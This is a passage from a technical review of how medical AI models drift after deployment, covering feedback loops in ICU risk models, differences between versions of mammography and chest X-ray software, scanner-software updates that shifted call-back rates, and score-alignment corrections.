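Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) argued in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless...* that the better a model and its treatments work, the faster the model appears to degrade. They concluded that refitting may not always be the best response. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, similarly found that replacing a risk score that already drives treatment leads to miscalibration.

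Feedback can also make a harmful model look right. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that estimates a 9% chance of survival for a stem-cell transplant patient with severe lung failure. The hospital offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients whose estimated chance is at least 10%. Similar patients don't receive ECMO and die, and after retraining, the model estimates their chance of survival at 0%.

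### What the feedback simulations found

In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) simulated this kind of self-fulfilling error with 31,269 intensive-care records from a US hospital. They assumed that whenever the model wrongly predicted death, doctors switched the patient to palliative care and the patient died. The false alarm then went into the next round of training as a correct prediction.

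As Adam and colleagues kept updating the model on distorted records, its false-alarm rate kept climbing, even though in one experiment the AUC hardly changed. In another experiment, a model trained on records from 1996 and 1997 and never updated performed better than one retrained every year on the distorted records. Without the distortion, yearly retraining worked much better than leaving the model alone. Performance worsened more slowly when doctors trusted the model less, and the researchers call their scenario a worst case.

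In the same study, retraining on only the latest year's data was one of the worst options. Earlier research on the same hospital had favoured that approach because it adapted fastest after a change of records system. A hospital that doesn't know whether feedback or new software has made its model worse could easily choose the wrong remedy.

A follow-up paper, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022), examined what makes the problem worse. Larger networks deteriorated faster when false alarms were common, because they could fit the wrong labels more closely. Frequent updates did little extra harm if the developers kept all the old data, but considerably more if they discarded it.

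*Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest of these simulations, which used 130,000 intensive-care admissions to study models that predict death and acute kidney injury. According to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), a model that predicted death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining. A new model for predicting death lost 8% to 15% if the hospital had already been using the kidney model, and when both were in use at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. Using one model can therefore make a hospital's records less reliable for training a new one.

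Retraining can help when feedback is absent. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, a model that predicted which emergency patients would need admission had an average AUC of 0.875 over six years without updates, and about 0.893 with retraining every six months. Quarterly retraining did no better. No staff acted on the predictions in this simulation, so it could measure the benefit of fresh data but not the harm from feedback.

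The evidence closest to real use comes from CHARTwatch, a model that has warned staff at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto about deteriorating patients since 2020. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) surveyed clinicians and reviewed charts for 100 consecutive alerts to estimate how often an alert prevented a deterioration. Of the rates they simulated, 10% was the closest to what they observed. They found that feedback would lower AUC by less than 2% at any one retraining, but that the losses would add up over time. This suggests that performance at that hospital would decline slowly, far from Adam and colleagues' worst case. Although the study used real alerts, it only simulated the repeated retraining.

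### When retraining settles down

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave the feedback problem a general mathematical form. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is supposed to predict. If θ stands for a model's parameters, D(θ) is the distribution of patients and outcomes that results from using that model. Retraining then follows the rule

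θₜ₊₁ = the parameters with the lowest average error on data from D(θₜ)

A model is stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model back. As *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) sets out, repeated retraining leads to a single stable model if

ε < γ ÷ β

Here ε is the most the data can shift per unit of change in the parameters. γ is a lower bound on how sharply the error curves upwards around the best parameters, and β is an upper bound on how quickly the slope of the error changes when the parameters or the data change. Roughly, repeated retraining converges if the model's effect on the data is small enough.

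For example, take a group of patients with a 50% risk of deterioration if untreated. Staff treat them more intensively when the predicted risk is higher, so that

observed risk = 50% − k × predicted risk

With squared error, the condition becomes k < 1. If k is 0.5 and the model starts by predicting a 50% risk, the observed risk is 25%. Retraining makes 25% the new prediction, so staff take fewer precautions and the observed risk rises to 37.5%. With further retraining, the prediction settles at 33.3%. If k is 1, the prediction keeps alternating between 50% and 0% and never settles.

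A stable prediction is not necessarily better for patients. The original prediction of 50% looked badly wrong because only 25% of patients deteriorated. The stable prediction of 33.3% is perfectly calibrated, but a third more patients deteriorate than under the original prediction.

A stable model is not always the most accurate one. Perdomo and colleagues show that the two are close under certain conditions, but *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs cases in which the only stable model has the highest error of any model, when each model's error is measured on the data that results from its use.

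The condition would be hard to use in a hospital. The guarantee no longer holds if any of its assumptions fails, and deep networks generally don't have the single bowl-shaped error curve it requires. The theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, no matter when a hospital uses it. Estimating ε would require observing how staff and patients respond to different models.

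### What the remedies cost

The simplest check for forgetting is to test every version on a fixed set of old, reliably labeled cases that developers never use for training. But the set becomes less relevant as patients and scanners change, and developers who test dozens of versions on it can end up tuning their models to it. Feng and colleagues' policies avoid this by testing only on newly collected data, which requires new labels and brings back the risk that alerts have changed the outcomes.

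A maker can limit bio-creep by comparing each new version with the original, but it then has to keep the original working and run it on new cases. To protect later improvements, it also has to compare new versions with the improved ones that came after the original, which takes more data and delays some good updates.

Neither check shows what harm an alert has prevented. Hospitals often run a silent trial before deployment, in which the model makes predictions that staff don't see. Adam and colleagues (2022) point out that such a trial can't detect this kind of feedback, because nobody acts on the predictions.

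After deployment, a hospital could hide a random sample of alerts and record how many of those patients deteriorate. In the example with 1,000 patients, estimating the 50% risk among flagged patients to within ten percentage points would take about 96 hidden alerts. If the alert prevents 90% of deteriorations, hiding those 96 would cause about 43 more patients to deteriorate. That would be very hard to justify if staff already believe the alert works, and easier if its benefit is in doubt.

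A cluster-randomised trial assigns whole wards or hospitals to use the model or go without it. The trial measures whether patients do better with the model, which matters more than the AUC. But Balcarcel and colleagues warn that such trials are expensive and can take several years, by which time the model may be out of date.

Developers can also leave suspect records out of retraining. In Adam and colleagues' simulations, dropping every patient the model had flagged worked better than more sophisticated methods of finding wrong labels. This is easy to do, but it discards many of the sickest patients, whose records are the most useful for training. Colacci and colleagues dropped only the flagged patients who did not deteriorate and found that this may help, but it could distort the predicted risks. In the example above, only the five flagged patients who deteriorated would remain, so the retraining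 data would show a 100% risk for flagged patients.

Causal methods try to estimate what would have happened without treatment. If staff treat 80 of the 100 flagged patients and 10 of the 20 untreated ones deteriorate, an analyst can count each untreated patient five times and recover the original risk of 50%. This requires records of who saw an alert and what they did about it. Vaid recommends that health systems start tracking the patients whom predictions affect. Feng, Pirracchio, Xia and colleagues (2023) report little agreement on which performance measure to monitor when a model affects the outcomes it predicts.

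The correction also assumes that treated and untreated patients are alike once differences in their records are accounted for. Staff usually treat the patients who look sickest, often for reasons they never write down, which would make the estimated risk too low. If staff treat every flagged patient, there are no untreated flagged patients for comparison.

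## Comparing two versions of a diagnostic model on the same cases

Most of the evidence on small losses and feedback comes from simulations, but researchers have also run successive versions of real products on the same patients' images. This is the cleanest way to test an update, because only the software differs. If a hospital instead compares last year's results from the old version with this year's results from the new one, its patients, scanners and staff may also have changed.

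### Two versions of a mammography model

The largest recent comparison is a Norwegian study, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026). It compared versions 1.7 and 2.1 of Transpara, a commercial model for breast screening, on 117,709 examinations of 47,840 women from 2009 to 2018. Version 2.1 has a different architecture and, according to its maker, was trained on data from more clinics and scanner brands. Both versions score each examination from 1 to 10, where 10 means a high risk of cancer.

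Radiologists had found 737 cancers at screening without the software. Another 200 were interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed in the two years after a screening that had found no cancer.

| Group | Examinations | Top score from version 1.7 | Top score from version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All examinations | 117,709 | 11,963 (10.1%) | 12,605 (10.7%) |
| Screen-detected cancers | 737 | 642 (87.1%) | 689 (93.5%) |
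| Interval cancers | 200 | 90 (45.0%) | 89 (44.5%) |
| Called back by radiologists, no cancer found | 3,071 | 774 (25.2%) | 963 (31.4%) |

The AUC for screen-detected cancers rose from 0.949 (95% confidence interval 0.939–0.959) to 0.976 (0.970–0.981). With interval cancers included, it rose from 0.908 (0.896–0.920) to 0.928 (0.917–0.938).

On average, the new version is better. It gave the top score to 642 more examinations than version 1.7 did, and 46 of these, or about 7%, were cancers, compared with 6% of version 1.7's top scores. But the scores of individual examinations moved both up and down.

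| Group | Moved into the top score | Moved out of it | Top score from both | Lower score from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen-detected cancers | 58 | 11 | 631 | 37 |
| Interval cancers | 23 | 24 | 66 | 87 |

The share of interval cancers with a top score barely changed, even though nearly a quarter of these cancers moved into or out of the top score. Across both groups, 35 cancers that had a top score from the old version did not get one from the new version. If a top score counts as a correct flag, these 35 changes are update-induced faults.

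Some of the losses are surprising. Both radiologists had considered three of the 11 screen-detected cancers at least moderately suspicious. Ten of those 11 were invasive, and six of the ten were grade 3, the most abnormal-looking grade, compared with nine of the 45 graded invasive cancers that moved up. On balance, the update gained 21 grade 1 cancers but only three grade 3 cancers. These numbers are small, and Larsen and colleagues found no obvious explanation for the changes in score.

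The update's effect on patients is less clear. Radiologists had already found all 737 screen-detected cancers, so higher scores on those mostly show closer agreement with radiologists. The software could help most with interval cancers, but the update made no overall difference for them. The data are also retrospective, and every image came from one model of Siemens scanner at two centres.

No radiologist saw the scores either, and in practice a score can change how carefully radiologists look. In the Swedish MASAI trial, which used version 1.7 and found 29% more cancers at screening with AI support, two radiologists read each examination that scored 10 and one read each of the rest. Under that arrangement, only one radiologist would read the examinations for the 11 screen-detected cancers that dropped below a score of 10. Larsen and colleagues suggest that version 2.1 might find even more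 cancers than the trial did, but nobody knows how many more women would be called back.

### Churn and backward compatibility

Predictive churn, the share of cases on which two versions disagree, can vary widely for the same gain in accuracy. When accuracy rises from 90% to 91%, churn can be anywhere from 1% to 19%, depending on how many of the new version's errors are on cases the old version got right (Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues, 2024, *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models*). The two versions of Transpara disagreed on whether to give the top score to 9.4% of screen-detected cancers (69 of 737) and 23.5% of interval cancers (47 of 200).

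Churn includes improvements, so it doesn't measure harm. Backward compatibility asks only whether the new version keeps what the old one got right. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), the score is

compatibility = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version gets right

For Transpara this is 631 ÷ 642, or 98.3%, for screen-detected cancers, and 66 ÷ 90, or 73.3%, for interval cancers. Among the women who were called back but did not have cancer, version 1.7 correctly gave 2,297 a score below the top one and version 2.1 did so for 2,108, so compatibility can be at most 91.8%.

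Bansal and colleagues argue that new errors matter because people learn when to trust a model. In their example, a doctor has learned that a model is reliable for elderly patients. An update raises the model's accuracy from 95% to 98% but introduces errors for elderly patients, whose results she no longer checks.

In a game that tested the idea, paid players judged whether objects were defective. They could accept an AI's advice, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or work out the answer themselves for no reward. The AI was right 80% of the time, so accepting everything earned nothing on average, and players had to learn which objects it got wrong. Halfway through 150 rounds, an update raised its accuracy to 85%. Players did better if the update introduced no new kinds of error, but if it did, they did worse than with no update, because they had to relearn when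 to trust the AI. The players weren't doctors and the game was artificial, but the result is a good reason not to judge an update on accuracy alone.

Ordinary retraining does little to preserve compatibility. When Bansal and colleagues trained a model to predict hospital deaths on 200 patients and then a new one on 5,000, the AUC rose from 0.68 to 0.77, but compatibility was only 40%. Few real updates would start from such a weak model. Penalizing new errors during training raised compatibility, and accuracy fell only slightly until the penalty became too large.

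Developers could also keep the old version and combine its output with the new version's, as *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (Adam, Haibe-Kains and Goldenberg, 2023) proposes. If a clinic flagged every woman with a top score from either version of Transpara, it would flag 700 of the 737 screen-detected cancers and 113 of the 200 interval cancers. It would also flag more healthy women, and a lower threshold on version 2.1 alone might work as well.

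### Compatibility without a threshold

The compatibility score depends on the threshold, which is awkward if doctors use a model to rank patients. *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility* (Ötles, Denton and Wiens, 2023) instead uses the same pairs of patients as the AUC. Of the pairs the old version ranked correctly, it measures the share that the new version also ranks correctly. In an example with 11 patients, the old version ranks 26 of 30 pairs correctly and the new one 28. The update fixes three pairs and breaks one, so rank-based compatibility is 25 ÷ 26, or 96%.

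If the new AUC is at least as high as the old one, and both are above 0.5, the measure cannot be lower than

(old AUC + new AUC − 1) ÷ old AUC

For Transpara, the minimum is 97.5% for screen-detected cancers and 92.1% when interval cancers are included. These figures are high even though 24 interval cancers lost their top score, because an examination with cancer can drop out of the top tenth and still rank above most examinations of healthy women. The threshold-based measure is more informative for a clinic that acts only on top scores.

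Ötles and colleagues tested a training method that rewards rank-based compatibility, using intensive-care records from 8,577 patients to predict deaths in hospital. With one choice of settings, the method raised compatibility from 0.947 to 0.966. The AUC fell by 0.009, with a confidence interval from a fall of 0.030 to a rise of 0.011. That interval includes losses larger than the gain in compatibility, although they describe discrimination as maintained. They did not test whether clinicians notice or benefit from higher compatibility, and nobody yet knows how much compatibility is enough.

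### Why retrained models disagree

Two models can disagree even if they have the same design and the same training data. A training process is underspecified if it can produce models that do equally well on the usual test but behave differently elsewhere. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random numbers used in training. Their accuracy was about 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, yet two copies disagreed on 16% of images on average. Retraining alone therefore causes some churn, whatever the developer meant to improve.

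They also trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease. The copies' AUCs varied more on images from a camera type missing from the training data than on the standard test. Two copies had nearly identical calibration on each of the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one. A similar experiment with skin photographs gave weaker results, because chance could explain most of the variation between skin types.

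An update can therefore match the old version on the maker's test images and still differ from it on images from a hospital's own scanner. The Norwegian results can't show how either version of Transpara would perform on images from another manufacturer's scanner.

Developers may be able to predict some of the cases on which an update will change a model's output. Watson-Daniels and colleagues found that the cases on which models that performed about equally well disagreed often included most of the cases whose predictions changed when a model was updated with new data. A developer could train several such models before release and check which patients they disagree about.

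### Updates to other diagnostic products

Updates can improve some diagnostic models much more than others. *Comparing different versions of computer-aided detection products when reading chest X-rays* (Qin, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) compares two versions each of two tuberculosis detection products on 12,890 images from Bangladesh. The AUC rose from 0.823 to 0.903 for CAD4TB and from 0.872 to 0.906 for qXR. With thresholds set to find 90% of cases, CAD4TB's specificity rose from 61% to 73%, so a clinic would pay for about 12 fewer unnecessary follow-up tests for every 100 people screened who don't have tuberculosis.

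Codlin, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs*, found a much less useful improvement in a third product. They ran two versions on images from 2,708 people in Vietnam, and the AUC rose from 0.76 to 0.78. But the new version also gave higher scores in general, so at the old threshold sensitivity rose from 90.4% to 96.4% while specificity fell from 45.8% to 23.1%. Using the new version at that threshold would have meant sending 570 more people for testing to find 17 more cases.

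After Codlin and colleagues reset the threshold to restore the old sensitivity, the new version was no better than the old one. Its higher AUC came mostly from thresholds that would miss at least a quarter of cases, which a screening programme would not normally choose. New versions can also give lower scores, as when CAD4TB's median score for people without tuberculosis fell from 53 to under 10.

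Some updates hardly change average performance. *Monitoring AI Software Updates in Mammography* (Taib et al., 2025) compared two versions of Lunit's mammography software on 600 British test cases. The AUC was 0.93 for the old version and 0.94 for the new one, a difference that chance could explain. The Norwegian interval cancers show that the average can stay about the same even when many individual results change.

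### When the test cases change too

A maker that updates a model repeatedly will also want fresh test cases, which makes it harder to tell whether the model improved or the cases got easier. Burgon and colleagues propose separating the two with a pair of measures:

learning = new model on new cases − old model on new cases

potential = old model on old cases − old model on new cases

Learning is the difference between the two models' scores in the paired comparison described above. For Transpara and screen-detected cancers, it is 0.976 − 0.949, or 0.027. Potential measures how much harder the new cases are for the old model, as the drop in its score from the old cases to the new ones. The change in the headline result is learning minus potential. Suppose the headline result rises from 0.6 to 0.8. If this is only because the new cases are easier, learning is 0 and potential is −0.2. If it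 is only because the model is better, learning is 0.2 and potential is 0.

A third measure, retention, is the new model's average performance on earlier test sets, with recent sets counting more. It can reveal forgetting that a test on current patients would miss.

Burgon and colleagues tested the measures on chest X-rays, updating a model four times while varying the mix of hospital image collections and X-ray types. When one population gradually replaced another, learning kept up with potential and the AUC stayed fairly stable. When they froze all but the model's last layer, learning stayed below potential and the AUC declined, though retention held steady. In a third experiment, with two changes of population, the AUC peaked when potential was lowest, which suggests that the peak was partly due to easier test cases.

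All three measures are averages, so they can't replace a count of individual changes. A learning score would be the same whether an update detected 47 cancers that the old version missed and lost none, or detected 58 and missed 11 that the old version had caught.

### Chatbots that answer medical questions

Comparisons between versions of general chatbots are harder to interpret, because the chatbots' answers vary at random and companies disclose little about what they changed. Accuracy has fallen in some comparisons and risen in others. *On the limitations of large language models in clinical diagnosis* reports that correct diagnoses fell from 29 to 19 out of 75 between two versions of GPT-4 in 2023. *The temporal changes in GPT-4 performance on UKMLA practice questions* reports that GPT-4's accuracy on 191 British medical licensing questions, with a list of answers to choose from, rose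 from 88.0% in June 2023 to 93.7% in December 2024.

*Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules* compared three chatbots' answers to 12 scenarios in April 2024 and March 2025. Gemini changed seven answers, Copilot five and ChatGPT four. Some answers moved closer to medical guidelines and others further away. Random variation may account for some of these changes.

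Updates can also change behaviour that accuracy tests don't measure. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 medical questions to models released from 2022 to 2025, three times each. The share of answers with a medical disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the single 2022 model to an average of 0.97% for the 2025 models. When they showed mammograms to three 2024 versions of GPT-4o, the share fell from 11.7% for the May version to 1.7% for the August version and 0% for the November version.

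Disclaimers became more common in at least one comparison. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gave them for chest X-rays 68.8% of the time, up from 54.1% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Sharma and colleagues counted only explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional or a substitute for one, so an answer that only told the user to see a doctor did not qualify. Their results show that a warning can disappear between releases, but they don't show that the medical advice got worse.

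It is difficult to predict which correct answers an update will make wrong. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined five updates within model families on six general, non-clinical benchmarks and found that no single signal, such as the new model's confidence, predicted these errors across tasks.

Going back to the old version also loses some correct results. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested models on judging search results and found that moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7% of the old model's correct judgements, while moving back lost 21.8% of the new model's. Transpara's update lost 1.7% of the old version's top scores on screen-detected cancers, and reversing it would lose 8.4% of the new version's.

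## Diagnostic models left unchanged while scanners and patients changed

Hospitals often keep one model for years while their scanners, image processing and patients change. The model then no longer receives the kind of images its maker tested it on. The comparisons of two versions covered the reverse case, in which the software changed and the images stayed the same.

### A mammography update in Scotland

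The clearest case comes from the breast screening service in Grampian, in north-east Scotland. Researchers in Aberdeen ran Mia, a commercial model made by Kheiron Medical Technologies, on stored mammograms from 55,916 screening visits between 2016 and 2019. Mia gives each woman a score from 0 to 1. The radiologists never saw the scores, so Mia's call-back rates are hypothetical.

All five of the service's mammography machines were Hologic Selenia Dimensions. Kheiron had calibrated Mia on several other machines, including an older Hologic model, but had not evaluated it on this one. At Kheiron's standard threshold of 0.1117, Mia flagged 47.7% of the women, while the service itself called back 5.0%. Mia still ranked the women well, with an AUC of 0.95, but most of its scores were too high for the threshold.

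Kheiron chose a threshold of 0.2938 for the site, using data from 16,204 screens that the researchers supplied. At that threshold, Mia's monthly call-back rate jumped on four of the mammography machines, on a different date for each, although Mia had not changed. The researchers found the explanation in the image headers, the text stored with each image to record details such as the machine and its software. The jumps coincided with an update of the machines' software from version 1.7 to 1.8.

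| | Machine software 1.7 | Machine software 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Mia's monthly call-back rate | 8.3–13.2% | 23.8–38.6% |
| First radiologist's monthly call-back rate | 3.8–6.9% | 2.5–7.9% |
| First radiologist's sensitivity | 85.4% | 87.9% |
| First radiologist's specificity | 95.1% | 95.6% |
| Threshold Kheiron then chose for Mia | 0.2712 | 0.4319 |

The staggered dates make the update a convincing cause, because a change in the patients would probably have affected all the machines at about the same time. In the total for the whole service, the four jumps would have blended into a gradual rise. The update included several enhancements that could affect the images, and the researchers did not identify which of them raised Mia's scores.

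With a separate threshold for each software version, Mia flagged 13.0% of women in the 45,444 screens kept for testing, down from 48.3% at the standard threshold. It also flagged fewer of the 303 cancers that screening had found, 277 compared with 298. The first radiologist flagged 261, with a call-back rate of 5.4%. Even with the new thresholds, Mia's call-back rate varied from 11.9% to 15.5% between machines of the same model.

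If the clinic had followed the usual advice and tested Mia on its own images before the update, it would have chosen a threshold of about 0.27. The call-back rate would have stayed fairly steady while the machines ran version 1.7, then roughly tripled after the update.

The radiologists' own results would have given no warning. There is other evidence that image settings affect people and models differently. *Influence of Mammography Acquisition Parameters on AI and Radiologist Interpretive Performance* (2025) covers 28,278 mammograms, read by radiologists and by a combination of 11 models. When X-ray exposure was one standard deviation higher, the models' specificity was 4.5 percentage points lower, while the radiologists' hardly differed. Firmer compression was associated with lower specificity for the radiologists but not for the models.

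### Thresholds from 2016 in the clinics of 2023

A more recent British study found a similar problem with Google's mammography model. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested the model on mammograms from 115,973 women, mostly taken in 2015 and 2016. The model flagged 6.5% of the women, and the first human reader flagged 5.5%. The researchers then connected the model to two London screening services for about two months from November 2023, again without showing anyone its results. They had set each service's threshold using data from 2016.

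After about two weeks, they found that the model was flagging far more women than they had intended, and they raised the thresholds.

| | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model, old threshold | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| First human reader, same period | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| Model, new threshold | 6.7% | 10% |
| First human reader, same period | 4.7% | 4.7% |

The AUC was 0.98 on both the old and the new mammograms, so the model still ranked the women about as well as before. The researchers wanted the model to flag at most two percentage points more women than the first reader did. With the new threshold, the model stayed within this limit at the first service but exceeded it by more than three percentage points at the second.

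They relied on the call-back rate because they did not yet know which women had cancer. Even with that information, the first period would have been too short to measure sensitivity, because it covered 3,678 women, of whom probably fewer than 30 had a cancer that screening found. Call-back rates also varied a lot from week to week, for both the human readers and the model. Chance alone can cause large swings. If a service screens 400 women a week and its true call-back rate is 5%, the weekly rate will usually fall between 3% and 7%.

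The cause is harder to identify here than in Scotland because several things changed over the seven or eight years. Kelly and colleagues point to newer machines, human readers who had become less likely to call women back, and a different mix of cases. The machines probably mattered. In the older mammograms, the model flagged 10.9% of the 4,692 women imaged on a Selenia Dimensions, the machine used in Grampian, but only 6.3% of the 77,840 imaged on the older Hologic machine. These were different women, so the machine may not explain the whole gap, but models from two companies both flagged unusually many women on the Selenia Dimensions.

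Kelly and colleagues expect that a new threshold can compensate for moderate drift, but that a large change in the images may require retraining.

### Correcting scores without knowing who is ill

Choosing a new threshold usually requires images from patients whose diagnosis is known, and in screening these take months or years to collect. *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* (Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues, 2023) proposed a method that needs no diagnoses. Several of the researchers worked for Kheiron, Mia's maker, but the team tested the method on models it had trained for the study.

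They call it unsupervised prediction alignment. It assumes that a new scanner changes the scores but not the share of patients who are ill, so the highest-scoring 10% of patients on the new scanner should correspond to the highest-scoring 10% on the old one. The method has three steps:

1. Collect the model's scores on a reference set of images from the old scanner and on a set from the new scanner, and work out what share of each set falls below each score.
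2. Match each score from the new scanner to the reference score with the same share below it, drawing straight lines between the matched points.
3. Convert every later score from the new scanner in this way, and compare the result with the original threshold.

In symbols, if F(s) is the share of scores at or below s,

aligned score = F_ref⁻¹(F_new(new score))

For example, a model might have a threshold of 0.30 and produce these invented scores:

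| Share of patients with a lower score | Score on old scanner | Score on new scanner |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 80% | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 90% | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 95% | 0.50 | 0.70 |

Without alignment, the call-back rate doubles from 10% to 20% when the new scanner arrives. With alignment, a new score of 0.50 becomes 0.30, so the model flags 10% again. A new score of 0.40 is halfway between 0.30 and 0.50, so it becomes 0.225, halfway between 0.15 and 0.30, and the model doesn't flag that patient. Alignment keeps the patients in the same order, so the AUC doesn't change.

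Raising the threshold to 0.50 would flag the same cases, but alignment also adjusts the scores. In one comparison, the average gap between predicted and observed risk was 0.13 on the reference scanner and 0.29 on a new one. Alignment reduced the new scanner's gap to 0.14.

Roschewitz and colleagues trained a mammography model, set its threshold so that sensitivity equalled specificity on images from a Hologic scanner, and tested it on three other manufacturers' scanners. The balance between sensitivity and specificity shifted on all three, and alignment largely restored it. Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) rose from 0.295 to 0.651 on the IMS Giotto scanner, but fell slightly on the Siemens scanner, from 0.599 to 0.594, and the GE scanner, from 0.644 to 0.640. On those two scanners, alignment only exchanged one kind of error for the other, which is still useful if a screening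 programme has planned its staffing around a particular balance. Results were similar for a model that detects cancer in tissue slides when it was tested on slides from two new hospitals.

They also simulated changes over time. In one simulation a new scanner gradually replaced the old one, in another it ran alongside the old one, and in a third an update suddenly made the images sharper. Each week, the method aligned each scanner's scores using that scanner's images from the previous two weeks. This kept sensitivity and specificity in balance, though in the first week after a sudden update the correction had to rely on images from before the change.

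About 250 patients from the new scanner were enough for good results. A busy screening centre could collect that many within days, but the four updated machines in Grampian averaged just under 400 screens a month each, so one machine would have needed almost three weeks.

### Sharper images or sicker patients

Alignment can do harm if the share of patients who are ill really changes. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients at one hospital have a disease, and a model flags 90 of them along with 30 healthy patients. At a second hospital with the same scanner, 200 of 1,000 patients have the disease. Without alignment, the model would flag about 180 of them. With alignment, it would flag only 120 patients in total, as at the first hospital, so it would miss at least 80 of the 200 who are ill.

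Roschewitz and colleagues acknowledge this. If the hospital knows the new prevalence, it can adjust the reference set to match. If nobody knows why the scores changed, they advise against automatic correction until staff have looked for other causes, and suggest a delay of a few days to allow for this. The method also can't help if the model has become worse at ranking patients. If it runs continuously, the operating point keeps moving, so the model is no longer strictly locked and regulators would have to agree to the procedure in advance.

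In *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification*, Gao, Kwon and Ramirez (2026) measured how much the assumption about prevalence matters. They tested models that identify dividing cells in breast cancer slides, each on a scanner whose images were not in its training data. One correction kept the share of flagged cells the same as on the old scanners, which is equivalent to alignment at a single threshold. Another shifted all the scores to match the predictions of a much larger model on the same images as closely as possible.

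The researchers compared the two corrections by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of dividing cells found with the share of flags that are correct. With the natural mix of cells, about 39% of them dividing, keeping the share of flags constant scored only 0.002 to 0.019 lower than the other correction. The gap was 0.061 to 0.083 when they changed the share of dividing cells to 20% or 60%.

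Other methods make the opposite assumption, that only the prevalence has changed. They failed even when the prevalence had not changed. On one scanner, 35% of the cells were dividing but a small model flagged only 21%. The methods treated the scanner's effect on the model's scores as a fall in prevalence, and estimated that 4% to 9% of the cells were dividing.

A hospital can't tell from scores alone which assumption is right, because a sharper scanner and a sicker population can both raise them. It needs other evidence, such as a few confirmed diagnoses or images of the same patients from both scanners. Gao and colleagues got this evidence from the larger model, but that worked only when the larger model itself performed well on the new scanner. One of the four large models they tried had a badly placed threshold, and correcting a small model to match it barely helped.

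### The same slides on several scanners

Researchers in pathology can scan the same glass slide on several machines, which removes any difference between patients. *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models* (Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 image models on 384 breast cancer slides, each scanned on five scanners. Nearly all the models were foundation models, large general-purpose models that turn an image into a list of numbers that a smaller model uses to make a diagnosis. The AUC mostly stayed similar across scanners, but the predicted probabilities shifted, so the right threshold depended on the scanner. Newer and larger models were not reliably more robust.

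Some models are much more stable when the scanner changes. In *Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology* (2025), Muhammad Ali, Vincent and colleagues scanned 339 prostate biopsy slides from Iraq on three scanners, one of them a cheap compact machine, and had three models grade the cancers. For every model and every pair of scanners, agreement between the grades was above 0.90 on a weighted scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Pathologists' agreement with one another averaged 0.799, so each model's grades varied less between scanners than grades typically varied between pathologists.

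Two of the three models were built on UNI and Virchow2, which Thiringer and colleagues had also tested. The training data may explain some of the difference. Muhammad Ali and colleagues used models trained on 51,247 slides to grade cancers, while Thiringer and colleagues had at most 825 tumours for training. The tasks also differed, which may matter because a probability can shift noticeably without changing a grade.

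There is also some evidence of good performance over several years of use. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) checked a Google model that screens for diabetic eye disease, using random samples taken about once a quarter from 2019 to 2023 across 45 sites and three types of camera. Among 4,537 patients, the model had a sensitivity of 97.0% and a specificity of 96.4% for severe disease, counting only images clear enough to grade. It rated four severe cases as moderate but still referred those patients to a doctor.

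These results are reassuring, but Brant and colleagues pooled all the years, so the average could hide a bad year. They also left out images their three expert graders could not agree on, which were probably harder for the model too.

### What image headers miss

The headers explained the Scottish case, but they don't record every change that matters. *Acquisition state behaves as a structured, measurable variable governing lung-nodule AI* (2026) examines the reconstruction kernel, the filter that turns a CT scanner's raw data into a sharper or smoother image. Changing the kernel changed the measured size of lung nodules. Doctors use size to decide on follow-up, so a patient could get different advice even though the nodule had not changed and the model had detected it with both kernels. The headers did not reliably identify the kind of reconstruction, but four simple measurements of the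 pixels did.

A header can also cause a failure when the images are fine. At the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, a computer system uses the headers to route each scan to a model. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) reports that after someone changed the description of one type of MRI scan, a model that maps nerve fibres in the brain stopped receiving scans. No test of the model's accuracy could have predicted this, but staff noticed because the model's weekly count of runs had dropped to zero. They ran the model by hand until they had updated the routing rules.

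### When the ranking changes too

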